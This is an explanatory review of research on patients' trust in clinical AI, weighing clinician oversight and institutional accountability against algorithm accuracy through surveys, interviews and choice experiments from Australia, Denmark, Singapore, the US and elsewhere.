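# Patients' trust in healthcare AI: the weight of clinicians, institutions and technical performance

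## What does it mean to say that patients trust a medical AI?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning (it learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) to help diagnose, treat, document or communicate in health care. More than 80% of the doctors who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* use AI at work, double the share in 2023, mostly for documentation and summaries. Patients' trust in such software has become a research field of its own. Many researchers in the field think that patients trust medical AI only under certain conditions, and that this trust comes more from their relationship with a clinician and the backing of an accountable institution than from how well the algorithm performs.

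The word "trust" has to cover a lot when we say that patients trust a medical AI. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026), an Australian survey, includes an ordinary example. A hospital doctor talks to Camila, who cares for her grandmother. The grandmother has severe dementia and has just come home after a urinary infection. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, turns the transcript of the conversation into a short summary for Camila to keep. The summary begins "Today, I met with Camila", where "I" refers to the doctor even though GPT-4 wrote the sentence.

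*Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery* (Major, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint-replacement clinic that used a commercial AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the paperwork. The scribe transcribed the conversation, extracted symptoms, findings and plans to make a clinical note, and then rewrote the note as a plain-language summary. A clinician reviewed each summary before it went to the patient through the online portal, by email or on paper.

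If Camila acts on a summary like this, she may be trusting that the software left nothing out. She may barely think about the software and trust that the doctor has read the summary. Or she may be trusting the hospital that chose the product, the company that built it, or a regulator she assumes has cleared it.

A regulator may never have cleared the AI tool that a doctor uses. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) does not treat a scribe that only records, transcribes and summarises consultations as a medical device, so it does not have to be on the TGA's register of approved devices. Britain's regulator adopted the same position in July 2026 for tools whose output a health professional reviews, according to the trade magazine National Health Executive. Both countries do treat software that suggests diagnoses or treatments as a device. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance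 action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the TGA has moved to act against companies whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval. When a scribe only summarises, the TGA makes the clinician responsible for verifying what goes into the record and for getting the patient's informed consent beforehand. Patients who trust a scribe because they think a regulator cleared it may therefore be relying on a check that nobody carried out, while the check that does exist depends on how closely a busy doctor reads the summary.

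(Zhou and colleagues call Camila a "consumer", their word for patients, carers and other users of health services. "Patient" will do for all of them unless the difference matters.)

### The claim and its three parts

Zhou and colleagues argue that patients' trust in healthcare AI rests more on the people and institutions that oversee an algorithm than on the algorithm itself. This comparison combines at least three claims that could each be true or false separately.

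Trust is conditional if it depends on safeguards, such as a clinician who reviews the output and can change or reject it, an identifiable person who must answer for errors, and a way to complain. Almost all trust depends on something, so the claim that patients' trust is conditional becomes testable only once it specifies which safeguards matter and how much they matter compared with accuracy. The claim would be doubtful if patients accepted a tool equally with and without the safeguards, or if safeguards affected their acceptance slightly while accuracy affected it a lot. It would be weaker evidence against the claim if people insisted on clinician review in a questionnaire and then acted on unreviewed advice, because people often settle for less than they want.

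The relational part holds that patients come to trust the AI through a clinician. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports an interview with a man it calls Benjamin, who explained his confidence by describing satisfactory treatment for a hernia, a knee joint and a shoulder, each at a different hospital. The researchers thought that this confidence extended to the technology that the staff used. Evidence against the relational part would be that patients who trust their doctor are no readier than others to accept the doctor's AI, or that a doctor's recommendation doesn't improve people's opinion of an identical output. Doctors might also lose some of their patients' trust by using AI. The relationship would still matter then, but AI would be weakening the trust in doctors that is supposed to lead patients to trust AI.

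Benjamin was probably trusting both surgeons and hospitals, which makes the institutional part hard to isolate. Institutional trust is trust in a hospital, health system, profession or regulator rather than in any one clinician. The claim is that patients accept AI because some such body is accountable, meaning that it must explain an outcome, correct it and bear the consequences. This claim would look weak if people who distrust their health system accepted its AI as readily as everyone else, if certification did not change patients' choices, or if large numbers of people willingly took medical advice from products with no health institution behind them.

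In all three parts, it is hard to separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of performance, because safeguards also carry information about performance. A patient who prefers a tool with a regulator's approval may care about accountability, or may only infer that approved tools make fewer mistakes. The best way to separate the two is to tell people how well the tool performs and vary the safeguards independently. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with 3,000 US adults. Its scenarios varied the AI's performance, whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it, whether it had national or local certification, whether a clinician was present and whether its data were representative. Even this doesn't fully solve the problem, since respondents may doubt the stated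 performance and treat the approval as extra evidence for it.

Much of the literature addresses the claim only indirectly. In *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 papers from 2022 to 2024 and sorted them by whom or what people had to trust. Twenty-eight papers concerned trust in the algorithm, while only four concerned trust in the humans involved and three concerned trust in organisations.

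### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be late and annoyed when it fails, but the clock has not wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* uses this example to explain a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, that trust can end in betrayal, or at least in being let down, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment.

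Trust, in this stricter sense, is reliance on someone you believe has a commitment or duty. A parent trusts a childminder to stay with the child, and if the childminder wanders off, the parent has a grievance as well as a practical problem. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Some say goodwill, others a moral commitment, and others a self-interest that includes the interests of the person trusting.

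Trust is an attitude of the person trusting, while trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. A careful pharmacist is trustworthy on her first day, before any customer trusts her, and a swindler can be widely trusted without deserving it. So no study of patients' attitudes, however well done, can establish that a medical AI deserves their trust, and more trust is not always better. In *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025) warn against overtrust, which is trust or reliance beyond what a system's reliability warrants. They adopt from earlier work the goal of "optimal trust", which is neither excessive nor deficient.

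Suppose that Camila's summary omits a change to her grandmother's medicines. If the doctor approved the summary without reading it, the doctor has let her down. Philosophers dispute whether the software could let her down in any sense that would not apply equally to an alarm clock.

Trust is also specific to a task: A trusts B to do X. Camila might trust the doctor to get the diagnosis right but not trust the hospital to keep the recording private. The phrase "patients trust medical AI" omits the task and is often vague about whom or what patients trust.

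Researchers use the word "trust" in many ways. The review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* cites an earlier analysis that gathered more than 300 formulations of the concept, and finds that researchers treat trust variously as a belief, a feeling, a willingness or a behaviour. In an influential 1995 definition, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor them. Only 20 of the 41 papers that Godinho Nascimento and colleagues reviewed defined trust. A respondent who ticks "moderate trust" on a questionnaire may mean only that the software is probably accurate, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

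### The AI that patients meet

For patients' trust, the main difference between forms of clinical AI is how much human work comes between the output and the patient. Decision support gives a clinician a score, a warning or a suggestion. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses health records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients may never learn that such a tool played a part in their care. Hekler and Buettner (2026) point out in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that US rules exempted the Epic model from review before it reached the market. Image-reading software marks or grades scans, photographs and tissue slides. Paige Prostate, for instance, looks for cancer in digital images of prostate tissue, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis.

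Patients may read text written by AI documentation tools. AI scribes draft notes, visit summaries, and referral and discharge letters. Similar software drafts replies to patients' messages, which a clinician can edit before sending. The text then reaches the patient under a clinician's name, whether a person or the software wrote it.

The output of autonomous clinical AI takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issues a referral decision by itself. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, call it the first autonomous diagnostic system in any medical specialty. Now called LumineticsCore, it is used at more than 1,000 American clinical sites. Public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are further removed from the clinic, because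 no clinician reviews the answer and no hospital selected the product.

Findings about trust in one kind of medical AI may not apply to another. A patient may be content for software to write up a conversation with their doctor but unwilling to let it decide on an operation. When a study asks about "AI in healthcare" in general, respondents may therefore have different systems in mind.

### What each kind of study can show

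*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a typical opinion survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked US adults how important it is that a doctor or other provider tells them about using AI in their care. With a well-drawn sample, such a survey shows how common a view is in a country and how groups differ. However, respondents rarely have to trade one thing for another. They can call clinician review, disclosure, privacy and a complaints route all essential without saying which they would give up for a more accurate test or a shorter wait.

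Surveys also produce correlations that are hard to interpret. *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*, a survey of adults in Saudi Arabia, linked trust in AI to the quality of people's relationships with their doctors. Good relationships may produce trust in AI, or trusting people may rate everything highly. The researchers call for experiments and studies that follow people over time. Interviews help explain people's reasons, but they give little idea of how many people share them.

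Choice experiments (also called conjoint or discrete choice experiments) require respondents to trade one feature against another. Respondents choose repeatedly between options such as a tool with 95% accuracy and no clinician review and a tool with 85% accuracy and review. From these choices, researchers estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. They often report a feature's relative importance, which is the gap in appeal between its best and worst levels divided by the sum of those gaps across all features.

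Relative importance depends on the range of values that researchers test, so percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable. In a made-up example, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% adds 3 points of appeal, clinician review adds 2 and an explanation adds 1. Accuracy then accounts for 3 of the 6 points, a relative importance of 50%. If the same experiment tested accuracy from 75% to 95%, with every ten percentage points still adding 3 points of appeal, accuracy's relative importance would rise to 6/9, or 67%, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

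The form of the question also matters. Hekler and Buettner compare a dermatology choice experiment, in which patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy, with a UK citizens' jury study, in which most participants chose accuracy when they had to pick one of the two for health care.

In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a short story and ask them to rate it. For example, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues varied the kind of AI support a physician received and when in the consultation the physician received it (*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, 2026). Because the versions are assigned at random, a reliable difference in ratings must come from the detail that varied. This makes vignettes the cleanest test of whether, say, a doctor's use of AI changes trust in the doctor. However, participants are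 only imagining an illness. The story also draws attention to a detail that a worried patient in a real clinic might never notice, and a half-point difference on a rating scale may not correspond to any difference in what people would do.

Observed behaviour is what people do when the stakes are real, such as whether they agree to an AI scribe, follow AI-supported advice or type their symptoms into a chatbot. It is the best check on what people say about themselves, but it measures reliance, and people can rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. A reader's letter in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) describes agreeing when a doctor asked to use an AI scribe, and feeling "a little freaked out" afterwards. A clinic would record that person as having consented. Other patients may use a chatbot late at night because nothing else is open, or refuse a scribe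 over privacy while thinking well of both the doctor and the software.

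## What do patients say they need before they trust medical AI?

When researchers ask patients what would make medical AI acceptable, most say they want a doctor to check its work and take responsibility for it. Zhou and colleagues (April 2026) draw the strongest conclusion from such answers, which is that trust depends mainly on the "social systems" around an algorithm.

The evidence comes from an online survey of 275 adults living in Australia, recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and through social media such as LinkedIn. The sample was well educated and comfortable with technology: 71% had at least a bachelor's degree, 16% had a doctorate, and about half used AI outside health care at least daily. Only 18 respondents were 65 or older.

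On a five-point agreement scale, 88.0% of respondents agreed that they would be "more comfortable" if their doctor reviewed AI-generated summaries before sharing them. Similarly, 90.9% agreed that clinicians "should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated outputs", and only three people disagreed. Most respondents (86.9%) also expected to hear how they could raise concerns about AI tools. Only 16.4% reported high or very high trust in healthcare AI, while 51.6% reported moderate trust and 32.0% low or very low trust. One person with little trust in the AI nevertheless expressed trust in the institutions that choose it: "I trust healthcare providers to choose AI technology that is ethical".

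Zhou and colleagues call clinician review "a key prerequisite for adoption". This claim is stronger than their question supports, because people can be more comfortable with a safeguard and still accept a tool without it. When a question mentioned no safeguard, 64.4% said they were likely to consent to AI-generated summaries in future. When the question added a doctor's recommendation, 70.2% were willing to use them. That six-point gap is small if clinician review is a prerequisite, although the two questions differ in other ways and some respondents may have assumed that a doctor would be involved anyway.

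Respondents also worried a lot about performance, with 75.6% agreeing that AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information and 72.7% that they might produce inaccurate or invented information. Many may want a doctor to review the summary because they expect mistakes in it. Zhou and colleagues say their strongest signal concerned governance rather than capability, but they let respondents demand safeguards and only express worry about accuracy. They never asked how important accuracy was, or whether people would be more comfortable with software that made fewer errors.

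### The blind comparison

Before answering the questions about review and responsibility, respondents read an excerpt from the doctor's conversation with Camila and two short summaries of it, one by GPT-4 and one by a practising GP, without being told which was which. Of the 275 respondents, 70.9% said they would prefer to receive the AI's summary, the same share thought it captured the key issues better, and 61.8% found it more empathetic or patient-centred. When asked which summary the AI had written, 53.8% picked correctly. Random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so there is no good evidence that respondents could tell.

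This complicates the conclusion about social systems. Respondents did not know whether a doctor had checked either text or who would answer for a mistake, so they judged the texts themselves. They liked that Summary A was "straight to the point", used people's names and had a warmer tone. Most of those who correctly suspected that an AI had written it still rated it as more empathetic and a better account of the key issues. Later in the same survey, 42.2% of respondents agreed that suspecting AI authorship would reduce their trust in a summary. The two results don't strictly conflict, because someone can prefer a text and trust it less, but suspicion seems to have had little effect on which text people preferred. Zhou and colleagues also write that people judge AI "primarily through the quality of the outputs they encounter", which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about social systems.

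The comparison also doesn't clearly show that technical performance matters more to patients than oversight. Both summaries read like a doctor's own note ("Today I met with..."), so respondents may have assumed that a doctor was responsible for both. If so, they saw no difference in oversight and based their preference on quality, and the result doesn't show how much quality they would give up to keep the oversight. Respondents could also check each summary against the conversation, which patients cannot do with an AI's reading of a scan. Much of the "quality" that people described was tone, and a summary can have an excellent tone but leave out a change of medicine.

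The test also used only one scenario and one pair of texts, and the AI's text always came first. The GP misspelled Camila's name and left out a word ("due a urinary tract infection"), so these errors may explain part of the AI's lead. Zhou and colleagues ran no hypothesis tests and describe the work as exploratory. A 71% preference among 275 people is far too large to be due to chance in who answered, but nobody knows whether the AI's lead would be as large against other doctors' summaries.

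At least one result in the same direction comes from people who were actually ill. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies, including one by Klotz and colleagues in which 17 pancreatic cancer patients rated a chatbot's answers slightly above specialists' answers for empathy, clarity and content.

### What hospital patients say

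The largest survey of patients, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), is also less tilted towards technology enthusiasts. It collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Staff handed out the questionnaires, about half of them in radiology departments, in 26 languages. The sample consists of patients who were present and willing to take part, so it does not represent any country's population.

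57.6% of these patients viewed the use of AI in medicine positively, and 43.6% had "much" or "very much" trust in an AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. The most useful question for the present purpose began, "Suppose an AI has about the same accuracy as doctors." Patients then chose who should make the diagnosis:

| Arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
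| AI and physicians together, physicians decide | 72.9% |
| AI and physicians together, equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and physicians together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

This is better evidence for the claim than anything in the Australian survey. The question holds accuracy constant, so a patient who takes it at face value must want the doctor in charge for some other reason, such as responsibility, judgement or the wish to deal with a person. Some patients probably didn't take it at face value and assumed that the doctor would catch errors. Notably, few patients wanted the doctor to work without AI.

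But the answer depends a good deal on the question. Busch and colleagues found that 42.9% of the same patients agreed they "would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision" for them, while only 6.9% had wanted AI to have the last word when it was as accurate as doctors. Part of the difference is between what patients would accept and what they prefer, and part may be due to the words "highly accurate". A researcher could use this one questionnaire to report either that very few patients want AI to decide or that more than two in five would let it.

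Explanations show a similar effect. Of the hospital patients, 70.2% preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and comprehensible reasoning to one with "a higher accuracy" and incomprehensible reasoning. In an American survey by Khullar and colleagues, which Busch and colleagues cite, only 42% were uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation. The first question made patients choose between comprehensible reasoning and higher accuracy, while the second asked whether the lack of an explanation bothered them. Neither specified how much accuracy was at stake, and a patient might give up half a percentage point for an explanation but not ten.

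Response options can also affect the results. Among the hospital patients, 71.4% preferred facilities that use AI, while 57.6% viewed medical AI positively. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may see AI as a sign of a modern hospital. A simpler explanation is that the question about general views had a "neutral" option, which 32.6% chose, and the question about facilities had none.

Surveys of mostly healthy people may understate how negatively patients view medical AI. Among patients who described their health as very poor, 55.8% viewed it negatively, compared with 6.6% of those in very good health. The very poor group had only 199 patients, but the association between poor health and negative views remained strong when the researchers allowed for differences between hospitals. They suggest that depression or bad experiences of care may explain some of it. Zhou and colleagues do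 not report their respondents' health.

### What patients say in interviews

Interviews can show what people think the doctor's role is, which surveys leave out. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine sites of one hospital network in New Jersey. These councils advise hospital managers on patients' concerns. The interviewees said they placed their trust in their clinician and would accept AI if the clinician stayed clearly involved. They expected the clinician to explain the technology, interpret its output and make the final decision, a role the researchers call a "bridge".

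In a short questionnaire before the interviews, patients rated their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, 3.33 (close to neutral) that they should have a right to opt out, and 1.38 that AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions. These patients wanted to be informed about the AI much more than they wanted a right to refuse it, and some did not want to hear about routine uses often. One of them said, "Ultimately I think one disclosure is fine per setting".

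Patients also wanted the hospital to have validated models, trained staff and set procedures for when the AI and a clinician disagree. Stein and colleagues group these as "systemic prerequisites for trust". But validation is also evidence that the algorithm works, so a patient who asks the hospital to validate its AI is asking about both performance and the institution. The interviews don't show which matters more to patients.

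The sample limits what anyone can conclude from this. Of those who filled in the questionnaire, 95% were white and non-Hispanic, and 81% had a degree. People who volunteer to advise a hospital probably also trust hospitals more than most patients do. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro code the transcripts first, then reviewed its work. When three of the researchers independently coded three transcripts, their agreement was modest, both with each other (an average kappa of 0.38) and with Gemini (0.34), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts of how often each theme came up therefore deserve little weight.

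The cancer studies show a similar pattern, with more exceptions. In the nine studies that compared arrangements of physicians and AI, Hilbers and colleagues found that most patients preferred a physician who uses AI to either one alone, and several studies attributed patients' trust to the physician's endorsement. But in six of the nine, some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it diagnosed more accurately than the physician. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which 11 people with Parkinson disease and six health professionals talked freely. Their discussions of trust centred on data safety and the system's accuracy and reliability, and human review came up as a separate theme.

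### When accuracy or attitudes to technology predict trust better

Two surveys reach conclusions that seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues. For *Trust in algorithmic decision-making systems in health*, Martens, De Wolf and De Marez surveyed 1,082 people in Flanders in June 2020, with quotas for gender, age and education. They described two systems: IBM Watson Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments to specialists, and Ada Health, a phone chatbot that suggests diagnoses directly to the user. They then tested how well people's beliefs about each system's accuracy, its fairness and their own control over it predicted their trust in it.

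Beliefs about accuracy and fairness were much more strongly associated with trust than beliefs about control. Each standardised coefficient below gives the rise in trust, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in one belief while the others stay the same.

| Belief | Watson Oncology | Ada Health |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Control | 0.09 | 0.20 |

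Together, the three beliefs accounted for 70% of the variation in trust in Watson and 65% in Ada, both high shares for a survey.

The result weakens the claim less than it appears to, because Martens and colleagues did not ask about clinician review or who would answer for errors, so their study could not show whether either matters. Their "accuracy" questions were about whether the developers would build an accurate system and whether the company would accurately turn personal data into insights. One of the fairness questions was about whether the company was fair, and the trust questions covered the data, the developers and the company. People were therefore largely judging an organisation, although it was a technology company rather than a hospital. Someone with a good general opinion of IBM would probably score it highly on everything, which would also produce strong correlations.

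People trusted Watson more than Ada, with scores of 62 and 55 on a 100-point scale. This may be because a specialist's presence reassures patients, but it could also be because the two systems have different makers and tasks, or because the questions about Watson always came first.

In the other survey, respondents' general attitude to technology was the best overall predictor of their answers, ahead of the particular use of AI they were asked about. Kauttonen, Rousi and Alamäki, in *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, asked 1,100 people in Finland in May 2023 about eight uses of AI, from activity trackers to a robot surgeon. They trained a machine-learning model to predict people's answers from 33 variables and measured how much each variable contributed to the predictions. The predicted difference between popular and unpopular uses was only about half a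 point on the rating scale.

Kauttonen and colleagues did not include the accuracy of the AI or the presence of a clinician among their 33 variables, so their survey cannot show whether either matters more than attitudes to technology. Their model explained 44% of the variation in the answers used to train it but only about 10% in answers from new people, which leaves most of the differences in trust between people unexplained.

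If people who like technology give higher ratings to almost any medical AI, then surveys of trust in healthcare AI partly measure how much respondents like technology, and their headline figures depend on who answered. The Australian sample of frequent AI users probably overstates trust among Australian patients, and even there only one in six reported high trust. Knowledge of AI predicts trust less reliably. Among the hospital patients, those who called themselves AI experts were the most positive (83.3%, against 38.0% of those who had never heard of AI). In Finland, however, people who rated their knowledge highest and those who rated it lowest were both more negative than those in between.

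### Why it is easy to agree with a safeguard

Like the Americans whom Pew asked about disclosure, the Australians did not have to give anything up to agree with any of the statements. Reviewing a summary takes a doctor's time, but patients who agreed that the doctor should do it did not have to accept a later summary, a shorter appointment or a higher bill in return.

*Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe about AI-written documents on clinical trials. Of these patients, 95.0% said that human involvement in the documents was very or somewhat important, and 92.9% said the same about disclosing the use of AI. But 66.9% also agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images". At least 625 patients must therefore have both called human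 involvement important and agreed that AI is always accurate.

Some of them may want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy, as the claim about accountability would predict. It seems more likely that many ticked "agree" without thinking much about the word "always". Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. This inflates support for safeguards when every statement about them is worded in their favour, as in the Australian survey. The survey had no statement such as "I would accept an unreviewed summary if it came the same day", which habitual agreers would also have agreed with.

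A tendency to agree with any statement can't explain most of the support, though, because only 12.7% of the Australians agreed that AI health tools are confusing or difficult to use. The 88% and 91% figures probably reflect a real and widespread wish, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to express it.

The item that got the most support, "Clinicians should remain responsible", has a separate problem. It is about duties, and a patient can agree with it without trusting the AI any more as a result.

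Edwards and colleagues also took a better approach, which was to ask the same question about versions with and without the safeguard. They asked patients how far they would trust a trial document written by AI alone, one written by AI and reviewed by a human, and one written by humans without AI. The shares with "some" or "a lot" of trust were 43.4%, 74.7% and 85.6% respectively. Human review therefore added 31 percentage points, which is good evidence that it matters to patients, and closed most of the gap between AI and human authorship. Still, more than two in five patients would place at least some trust in a document that nobody had checked, so review improves the document for them but isn't something they need before they trust it at all.

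These answers also didn't require patients to give anything up, and patients who rate all three versions may feel they are expected to rank them. The question didn't give an error rate for each version, so some patients may have valued review only because they assumed it would remove mistakes. If 1% of unreviewed summaries and 3% of reviewed ones contained an error, patients would have to choose between greater accuracy and a doctor's review.

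## When patients must choose, does accuracy or human responsibility count for more?

Choice experiments make people give something up, so they are the best available test of whether patients care more about the humans and institutions around a medical AI than about how well it performs. Their results conflict. In Denmark and Singapore, a doctor's responsibility for the decision mattered most and the AI's performance mattered little. In a larger American experiment, performance mattered most, as it did in just over half of the cases in a 2026 review. Much of the conflict, though probably not all of it, arises because the American experiment included AIs that performed worse than a doctor and the Danish and Singaporean ones did not.

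### How choices become numbers

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 Danes to imagine that a hospital would use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. On each of 12 screens, respondents compared three AI systems and picked the best one or "None of these". The systems differed in six features (attributes), each with two or three possible values (levels). For example, one system might perform better than a physician, with responsibility resting with the AI, while another might perform only as well as a physician, with responsibility resting with the physician.

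The statistical model behind the results gives every level a number, its part-worth utility, and adds up the numbers for a system's six levels to get the system's total appeal. The higher a system's appeal compared with the others on the screen, the higher the predicted chance that people pick it. Software then searches for the part-worths whose predictions best match the choices people made. These were the Danish results:

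| Attribute | Best level | Worst level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician responsible (1.900) | System responsible (−1.900) | 3.800 |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | No explanation (−0.836) | 1.942 |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 1.204 |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | Equal to a physician (−0.319) | 0.586 |
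| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (−0.123) | 0.246 |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only (0.060) | Less and very severe (−0.060) | 0.120 |

The numbers for each attribute's levels average zero, so a negative number means only that a level is less attractive than the attribute's average level.

In the usual model for predicting choices from part-worths, the odds that someone picks one system over another are *e* raised to the power of the difference between the systems' total part-worths. A system that performs as well as a physician, with the physician responsible, has a total of 1.900 − 0.319 = 1.581. A system that performs significantly better but is itself responsible has a total of 0.267 − 1.900 = −1.633. If the two are otherwise identical, the difference is 3.214 and the odds are about 25 to 1, so a person with exactly the average Danish part-worths would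 choose the system with a responsible physician about 96% of the time. Ploug and colleagues did not work out this example, and few people have average preferences, but it gives an idea of how much more responsibility counted than performance.

Each attribute's relative importance is its share of the summed gaps (7.898), which is 48.1% for responsibility and 7.4% for performance. Ploug and colleagues published slightly different percentages (46.8% and 6.6%), which match a formula that divides each attribute's best part-worth by the sum of the best part-worths. The ranking is the same under both formulas.

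### The two experiments that favour human responsibility

The Danish result is the strongest evidence from any choice experiment that patients care more about who is responsible for an AI than about how well it performs. Explanation had the second-largest weight, at 27.3%, and testing for discrimination the third, at 14.8%. These weights barely differed between groups of respondents. About 37% of respondents had a chronic illness and 14% had been in hospital in the past year, and neither group differed significantly from the rest. This offers some reassurance that the result doesn't come only from healthy people who rarely think about hospitals.

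*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Danish questionnaire for Singapore, where 596 people completed it between August and October 2023. Responsibility again came first, with a relative importance of 31.5%, followed by explainability (27.7%) and testing for discrimination (15.9%). The AI's quality accounted for only about 9%. These four attributes ranked in the same order in two quite different countries, although the Singapore respondents belonged to a panel run by a bioethics centre and had probably thought about such questions more than most people.

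The drop from 46.8% to 31.5% doesn't necessarily mean that Singaporeans care less about responsibility. Toh and colleagues seem to have calculated importance for each respondent and then averaged the results, whereas the Danish figures match a calculation from average part-worths. If half of the respondents want AI only for minor illnesses and the other half want it for severe ones too, their part-worths cancel out in the average, and severity looks unimportant even though it matters to all of them. Calculating importance for each respondent first avoids this problem. Severity accounted for 1.5% in Denmark and about 11% in Singapore, which is the kind of difference that the change of method would produce.

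Toh and colleagues also write that their respondents preferred explainability more strongly than a doctor's responsibility. They base this on "can be explained like a doctor's" having the highest part-worth of any level. This may be an artefact of the number of levels in each attribute. When part-worths are centred on zero, the better of two levels gets only half of the gap between best and worst, while the best of three can get up to two-thirds. Explainability had three levels and responsibility had two, so the comparison favoured explainability.

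A more serious problem is that respondents may have understood the alternative to a responsible doctor in different ways. In Denmark it was worded "System responsible for decision". A computer cannot apologise, pay compensation or lose its licence, so many people may have taken this to mean that nobody would answer for a mistake. Others may have thought that the AI would decide without a doctor looking at the case, and so objected to the lack of clinician review rather than the lack of accountability. Neither experiment offered an option in which a hospital or manufacturer answers for the AI, which patients are more likely to meet in practice. The experiments therefore show that people strongly dislike leaving responsibility with a machine, but they provide little evidence of how much a doctor's responsibility is worth to patients compared with a hospital's.

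### The American experiment

Bracic and colleagues asked their 3,000 American adults to imagine a less serious medical problem, a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Respondents saw six pairs of these visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. All the visits cost the same.

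The researchers report the results as average marginal component effects. Each effect is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. These effects require less modelling than part-worths because the features varied at random, so if respondents chose visits with a clinician more often, the clinician must be the reason.

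A clinician's presence raised the chance that respondents chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Half of the visits had a clinician and respondents had to choose one visit from each pair, so they must have chosen about 59% of the visits with a clinician and about 41% of those without. When only one visit in a pair had a clinician, respondents chose that visit about 68% of the time.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on probability of choice |
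|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 0.119 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 0.111 |
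| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American medical centre | No certification | 0.111 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 0.078 |

The AI's performance had the largest effect. An AI better than a specialist raised the probability of choosing a visit nearly three times as much as FDA approval did. Improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner (GP) to a GP's level raised it about as much as adding a clinician did, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern, except that GP-level performance raised trust more than a clinician's presence did. When respondents explained their first choice in their own words, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician.

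This is evidence against the view that the people and institutions around an AI matter more to patients than the AI itself. They still matter, since every safeguard in the table made people more likely to choose a visit even when they had been told how well the AI performed. Doubts about the stated performance probably can't explain the clinician's whole effect, because in this story a clinician can also answer questions, notice a second problem and prescribe a cream.

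### How bad an AI was on offer?

The American ranking depends heavily on how low the performance scale goes. Bracic and colleagues measured all three performance effects against a baseline AI that is worse than a GP. Ploug and colleagues left out such systems because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce them. They concede that including them would probably have given performance more weight. The Singapore study also left them out, and its lowest level was "As good as a doctor's".

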